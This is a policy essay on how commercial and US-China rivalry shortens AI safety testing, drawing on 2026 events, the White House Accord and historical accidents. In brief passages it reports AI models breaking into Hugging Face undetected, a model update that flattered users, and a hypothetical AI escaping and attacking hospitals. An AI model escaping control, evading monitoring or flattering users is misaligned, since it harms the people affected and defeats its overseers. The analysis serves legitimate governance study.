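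Meta is a less certain example. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg described a months-long delay to the company's Muse model but opposed a slowdown across the industry. He argued that companies already had strong commercial and legal reasons to make AI safe. The delay fits his view that a company can hold a model back without an agreement. But companies also delay models that perform badly or cost too much to run, so the delay alone is weak evidence that Meta acted out of concern for safety.

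### Rivals ask for a slower pace

The incidents also led to a public campaign. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours.

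Amodei made his own call for slower development, though not a complete stop, in an essay published on the weekend of 12 September, and leaders at three rival companies backed it within a day. Martin explains in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that many people in the industry believe someone will eventually build any technology that is possible. They therefore hope to gain time for safeguards rather than prevent self-improving AI for good.

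These calls are some of the best evidence that rivals choose less safety than they want. Leaders who were content with the pace would not have needed the others to slow down too. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies see their position as a prisoner's dilemma.

Still, it is easy to ask everyone to slow down, especially when no mechanism exists to make it happen. A common limit might also suit companies that are already ahead by making it harder for others to catch up. AI shares fell after the essay, which gave the leaders a reason to hesitate. Altman did say that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares. If the company kept to that, the delay would be stronger evidence of sincerity than a statement.

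Companies also have financial reasons to move fast, whatever their leaders believe. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that businesses will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Laboratories need better models to earn that money back and to keep customers from switching to cheaper open-weight models.

### The White House Accord

The American government responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is his name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the accord's six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of Musk's SpaceX.

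According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and supervision by their boards. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms more sceptically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

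The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines for four of the Accord's main goals, with no penalty for missing them. By 31 December each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

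Audits could help with one cause of racing, because a laboratory that knows its rivals are testing properly has less reason to skip its own tests. This kind of reassurance works in a Stag Hunt. But the Accord sets no common speed, so each company still gains from finishing early, as Gan argued.

Auditors may be less strict when the companies they audit choose them. In New York State, private garages test cars' exhaust emissions, and drivers can go to another garage if one is strict. Victor Bennett and colleagues found in 2013 that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. AI companies will also hire their own auditors, and an auditor with only six customers may hesitate to fail one for fear of losing it. Mills reports that some people already distrust independent evaluators because of their close ties to the industry and its funders. The government could reduce this problem by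 assigning auditors or by requiring companies to publish the auditors' findings.

### Does a careful company make the race worse?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, partly because of concerns about safety. The company argues that others will build frontier AI anyway, so it is better to have careful developers among the leaders, where they can study the most capable models and influence governments and rivals. Amodei has made a similar argument about countries. According to Semafor's summary of one of his essays, democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe.

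Anthropic describes a "race to the top," in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the others. Some of the record supports this. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within eight months. But companies later added clauses to the same frameworks that let them lower their standards if a rival did.

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in about August 2026, argues that the wish to lead has fed the race. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published in November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) says he thinks the company's leaders sincerely want to do good, and that this is part of the problem. If employees believe that Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals, keeping it ahead seems like a moral duty, and they can justify almost any compromise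 that helps.

By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Anthropic's own statements support the early part. In March 2023 it wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, and had begun releasing it once the gap with public models was smaller.

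Zarkesh says Anthropic sped up the race by improving the best models and by pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. It also helped Chinese companies, which trained their models on Claude's answers. He thinks the company's distrust of OpenAI and China has also made cooperation harder. Staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of their rivals, because the case for staying ahead of them weakens as they appear more trustworthy.

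He also credits Anthropic for recent sacrifices. It has brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. He praises OpenAI for publishing in November how well its base models predict text. This is a closely guarded measure of progress, and rivals might use it to agree on a common pace. He accepts that it is only a rough guide to danger, and that OpenAI may favour it because it suits the company's position.

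Zarkesh, a former insider, is a good witness to how his colleagues justified their choices, but he is less able to show what the industry would have done without Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Anthropic was still holding Claude back, and ChatGPT's success set off much of the commercial race. Anthropic's early restraint did not prevent that race, but the company has since become one of the leaders, so its speed now matters far more to its rivals than it did in 2022.

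His argument about motives also applies to other laboratories. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they feared what would happen if Google controlled advanced AI, and Musk later founded xAI as an alternative to OpenAI. Both were meant to be the responsible laboratory, but founding them also added two competitors.

### Was competition the cause?

A company can shorten its tests for reasons unrelated to its rivals. The table lists what we would expect to see if each explanation were true.

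| If the main cause was | We would expect |
|---|---|
| Competition | Testing to shrink when a rival is about to launch, and to recover when rivals delay |
| Cost | Testing to shrink as it becomes more expensive, even with no close rival |
| Better tools | Shorter tests that find as many problems as the longer ones did |
| A lower view of the risk | Less testing of the abilities that the company now thinks are less dangerous |

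The launch of GPT-4o the day before Google's conference and the testimony of testers who blamed competition are both consistent with companies cutting safety to compete. But the launch date could be a coincidence, and outside testers may not know why executives set a deadline. Kaplan's explanation is stronger evidence, because he spoke for his company and admitted something that could damage its reputation for caution. However, a company might also blame its rivals when it drops a promise it now finds inconvenient.

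Some failures happen without obvious time pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later explained that some expert testers had felt something was wrong, but it released the update anyway because automated tests and user trials looked good. More time might not have helped, since OpenAI already had the testers' warning and gave more weight to the measurements.

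The companies that paused in 2026 slowed down because the incidents had convinced them that the danger was real, even though competition was as fierce in August as it had been in June. This shows that companies can choose more safety under the same competition, though competition may make them demand more evidence before they accept a delay.

If researchers knew how long each company had tested each model, they could compare models of similar ability and see whether testing was shorter when a rival's launch was close, much as Bennett and colleagues compared garages with many and few competitors. They would also need to know what the tests found, to tell efficient testing from hurried testing. Internal messages about launch dates would help too, and courts may obtain some of them in current lawsuits against AI companies. To measure the effect of competition in the laboratory, researchers would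 only need to add a group to Domingos and Han's game whose members play the same rounds without a rival.

The Accord's auditors could record much of this information, including when a company finished training a model, how many days its testers had, and which problems remained at release. The commitments made so far don't include publishing such a record.

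## Does rivalry between states leave less time for safety?

A government can make every AI company in its country hire an auditor, and its courts can make careless companies pay for the damage they cause. Nobody has that authority over the United States and China. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but either country can veto them. If one broke a promise to slow AI development, the other could only protest, retaliate or hurry to catch up.

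### What changes when states compete

A government may believe that losing an AI race would end its country's independence, whereas a company would lose customers. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Enmity, in race models, is how bad a competitor thinks it would be for a rival to win. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes fewer safety precautions as enmity rises.

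Governments can also hide accidents more easily than companies can. Martin notes that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research published a postmortem after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If the models had belonged to a military laboratory, officials could have classified the whole episode, and other developers would have learned nothing from it. Outside testers would also have needed security clearances, which governments rarely give to their critics.

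Political deadlines can be harder to move than commercial ones. A company can postpone a launch and blame a technical problem, but a president who has promised a result before an election, or before a rival achieves it, has to admit failure in public if it is late. In wartime, the pressure to act quickly also affects individual decisions to attack. Arbel and Tokson point out that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission, because waiting for a person would make the drones less effective.

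But a government has reasons to be more careful than a company. A company's shareholders can lose only what they invested, while a government has to answer for harm to its whole population. A government can also order all its companies to slow down together. Rivalry between states therefore leaves less time for safety mainly when leaders fear the other country more than an accident.

### Why security can rise while safety falls

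A government that fears a rival has a reason to protect its AI from theft, because it loses its lead as soon as spies copy a model. A skipped test may cause no problems for years, so the same fear can lead the government to pay for guards and background checks but shorten testing.

Some security measures also make safety work harder. A laboratory that hides its methods can't easily let university researchers look for flaws, and one that excludes foreigners may lose some of its best safety staff. If a laboratory divides a project into compartments, the people who discover a problem may not know who else needs to hear about it. Employees who object to a launch may risk prison if they tell a journalist.

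Work on security and work on safety reinforce each other when the danger is that a model will escape or end up in the wrong hands. Isolated networks, limited permissions and good activity logs hinder both spies and a misbehaving AI. The economist Kenneth Rogoff recounts in *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, published in Pearls and Irritations, that nobody noticed the Hugging Face break-in for days. Better monitoring could have caught either the models or a human intruder.

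Good security also protects a developer's lead over its rivals. The developer could use the extra time for testing, although it might build a more powerful model instead. Governments can give independent inspectors security clearance, so secrecy need not rule out all outside review.

### Windscale, Sverdlovsk and Apollo 1

In the 1950s Britain was in a hurry to build a hydrogen bomb. The United States had ended most nuclear cooperation in 1946, and British leaders hoped that a successful bomb would win it back. They also feared that an international ban on testing might come before the bomb was ready. Two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, already made plutonium for weapons. Engineers adapted them to make tritium, a form of hydrogen the bomb needed, by loading them with a flammable lithium-magnesium alloy.

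The graphite inside the reactors stored energy, and the staff periodically heated it to release that energy safely. During one of these operations, on 10 October 1957, they found one reactor on fire. The fire burned into the next day and spread radioactive iodine over the countryside, and officials banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Filters on the chimneys prevented worse damage. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding them late in construction, and they had become known as Cockcroft's Folly.

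An official inquiry found that the operators had heated the reactor a second time too soon and too quickly, and that their instruments and instructions were inadequate. Lorna Arnold, the official historian, later described how military demands had overstretched the staff and the reactors. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published only a summary of the inquiry's report because he worried that the full version would harm his negotiations with Washington. The public could not read the rest until 1988. The government got what it had hurried for. Britain tested a true hydrogen bomb four weeks after the fire, and the Americans resumed cooperation the next year.

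The effect of rivalry is clearer in the cover-up of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak than in the leak itself. On 2 April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory there released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without a replacement. This was an ordinary mistake, and he did not blame it on a deadline.

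However, the Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so it could not explain the leak without admitting it was breaking the treaty. Officials blamed contaminated meat, the KGB confiscated hospital records, and local doctors treated the first patients without knowing about the leak. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Two years later, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak.

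Apollo 1 had the most famous deadline of the three, President Kennedy's 1961 goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. On 27 January 1967 three astronauts died in a fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Their capsule held pressurised pure oxygen and plenty of flammable material, and its hatch opened inwards, so the pressure held it shut. Investigators criticised the wiring and workmanship, and faulted NASA for not treating the rehearsal as hazardous. Gene Kranz, a flight director, told his staff a few days later that they had cared too much about the schedule.

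Valentin Bondarenko, a Soviet trainee, died in 1961 after a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber, but the Soviet government kept his death secret until 1986. NASA already knew that oxygen fires were dangerous, so the news might not have saved the Apollo 1 crew, though it would have been a vivid warning. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA redesigned the capsule and flew no astronauts for 20 months. It still landed on the Moon in July 1969, which shows that the leader in a race can sometimes stop for safety and still win.

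### Locks on American nuclear weapons

During the same rivalry, the United States spent decades making its nuclear weapons safer. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer who reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one from exploding.

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe. Designers also made the warheads less likely to explode by accident. Under a 1968 standard, if a warhead's conventional explosives went off at one point, the chance of a nuclear blast bigger than four pounds of TNT had to be below one in a million.

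The locks are a security measure against thieves and disobedient officers, and the warhead standard is a safety measure. Governments had strong reasons to want both, since an accidental explosion in North Carolina would have killed Americans and a stolen bomb could have started a war. Neither measure required the country to stop building weapons. Even so, some commanders worried that locks would prevent them from firing in a war, and in 1990 a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell found that many weapons still lacked the best safety features.

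This suggests that state rivalry threatens some kinds of AI safety more than others. Officials are likely to want monitoring and shutdown controls, which help them keep command of their own systems. They have less reason to want six months of testing that might delay a new weapon, or a public report that reveals its weaknesses. The United States also described its locks publicly in December 1962, partly hoping the Soviet Union would copy them. A country can share a safety method even with a rival, as long as the method doesn't make the rival's weapons more powerful.

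We can't tell from these cases how much rivalry adds to the risk, because industries without a foreign enemy have serious accidents too. The civilian power station at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. Engineers also knew how to prevent much of what went wrong in these cases, with a filter, better instruments or a hatch that opened outwards. Nobody yet has a comparably reliable way to control an AI far more capable than people. Extra time could therefore help more with AI than it would have at Windscale, but only if safety researchers use it to make progress. All these disasters were also small enough for people to learn from them afterwards, which may not be true of a disaster caused by AI.

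### China as an argument against safety rules

Soon after returning to office in January 2025, President Trump cancelled the Biden administration's order that made AI companies report their safety tests. A few days later he told officials to change policies that might hold back AI development. Arbel and Tokson think the idea of a race with China is central to this turn against regulation. Vice President JD Vance warned that if the country paused to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI from the People's Republic of China.

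Lobbyists used the same argument in 2025 to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and advertisements for the ban said that "we can't let China get the upper hand." The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill, but the argument has remained popular with officials. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

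The argument is much stronger against some rules than others. If American companies are three months ahead, an extra month of mandatory testing could shorten their lead by a third, unless Chinese companies did the same. Reporting the results of tests they have already run takes some staff time but hardly delays a model. Cancelling the reporting requirement therefore saved the country little time and left officials less able to notice a danger.

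Rogoff says American technology firms' main argument against regulation is the fear of losing ground to China. He replies, much as Arbel and Tokson do, that a lead that China can copy or steal isn't worth a permanent race. He thinks lasting safety will require some international cooperation.

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI laboratories called for slower development. When reporters asked Trump about it the next day, he accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen." He said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also reports that he thought winning would help to deal with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" as long as the country kept its lead.

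Trump then went further online, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and arguing that China would gain most from a slowdown (*Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*, 2026). Despite his argument about China, he published the White House Accord two weeks later, accepting safety measures that did not slow AI development.

### Pressure on Chinese companies

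China's behaviour has begun to change, which bears on the argument some American officials make that they can't slow down because China won't. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Developers published a safety report with only 3.6 per cent of them (about 31).

Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside tests for severe risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai carried out security reviews before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.

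Some of the pressure for AI safety comes from the Chinese government. In September it added loss of control to the dangers listed in its AI safety framework, and officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Thorbecke thinks a ruling party obsessed with control has little reason to let AI operate unchecked, even though officials publicly dismiss talk of human extinction as American fearmongering. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said that self-improving AI will require international cooperation.

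These announcements cover only a few months, and Thorbecke herself doubts that they will be enough. Alibaba may have had commercial reasons to keep its best model closed, and a safety report doesn't prove that a company would delay a launch. Still, the announcements make it harder to argue that any American caution would let a reckless rival take the lead. If more Chinese companies keep their best models closed, citizens could also have less powerful AI of their own.

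### The talks in Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments put this in writing. The Chinese text appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American text is almost identical but uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

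Before the next summit, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but didn't explain what these would be. China's official account included one line on the subject, about preventing security risks and keeping AI "always under human control."

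Bessent also announced an understanding on military AI, but described it in two ways in one interview. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version would let AI make many smaller decisions alone. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding.

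| Subject | How the governments recorded it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' statements in September | Whether it will produce common testing rules |
| Incident channel | Both governments' statements in September | Which incidents count, who staffs it and what follows an alert |
| Military crisis communication | A promise in September to sign a memorandum | Whether it will cover AI |
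| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks in November | What they are |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's remarks in November | Which decisions count and how either side would check |

The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If a Chinese company's AI escaped and attacked American hospitals, a prompt warning might persuade Washington that the attack was an accident and not an act of war. But this requires one government to admit its mistake quickly, which the Soviet Union failed to do over Sverdlovsk, and the other to answer the call. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

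A channel like this doesn't slow a race by itself. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, yet the Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads to about 40,000 by 1986. The two countries didn't agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972. The AI talks are at a similarly early stage and, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), include no commitment to slow development. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

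Those limits may do more than the talks to create time for safety, if they lengthen the American lead and companies use the extra time for testing. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in making its own advanced chips. If he is right, American companies have more time for caution than officials usually suggest, although Chinese models trail by much less than Chinese chips. But the limits could also convince Beijing that it has to hurry.

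Sharing test methods could make safety work more productive, but it would not give laboratories more time to do it. To provide that time, both governments would have to require a minimum period of testing before a company could release a powerful model or use it internally. If each required 60 days, neither country would fall behind the other by waiting. Each would need a way to check that the other's laboratories were complying, and the published results of the two summits don't provide one.
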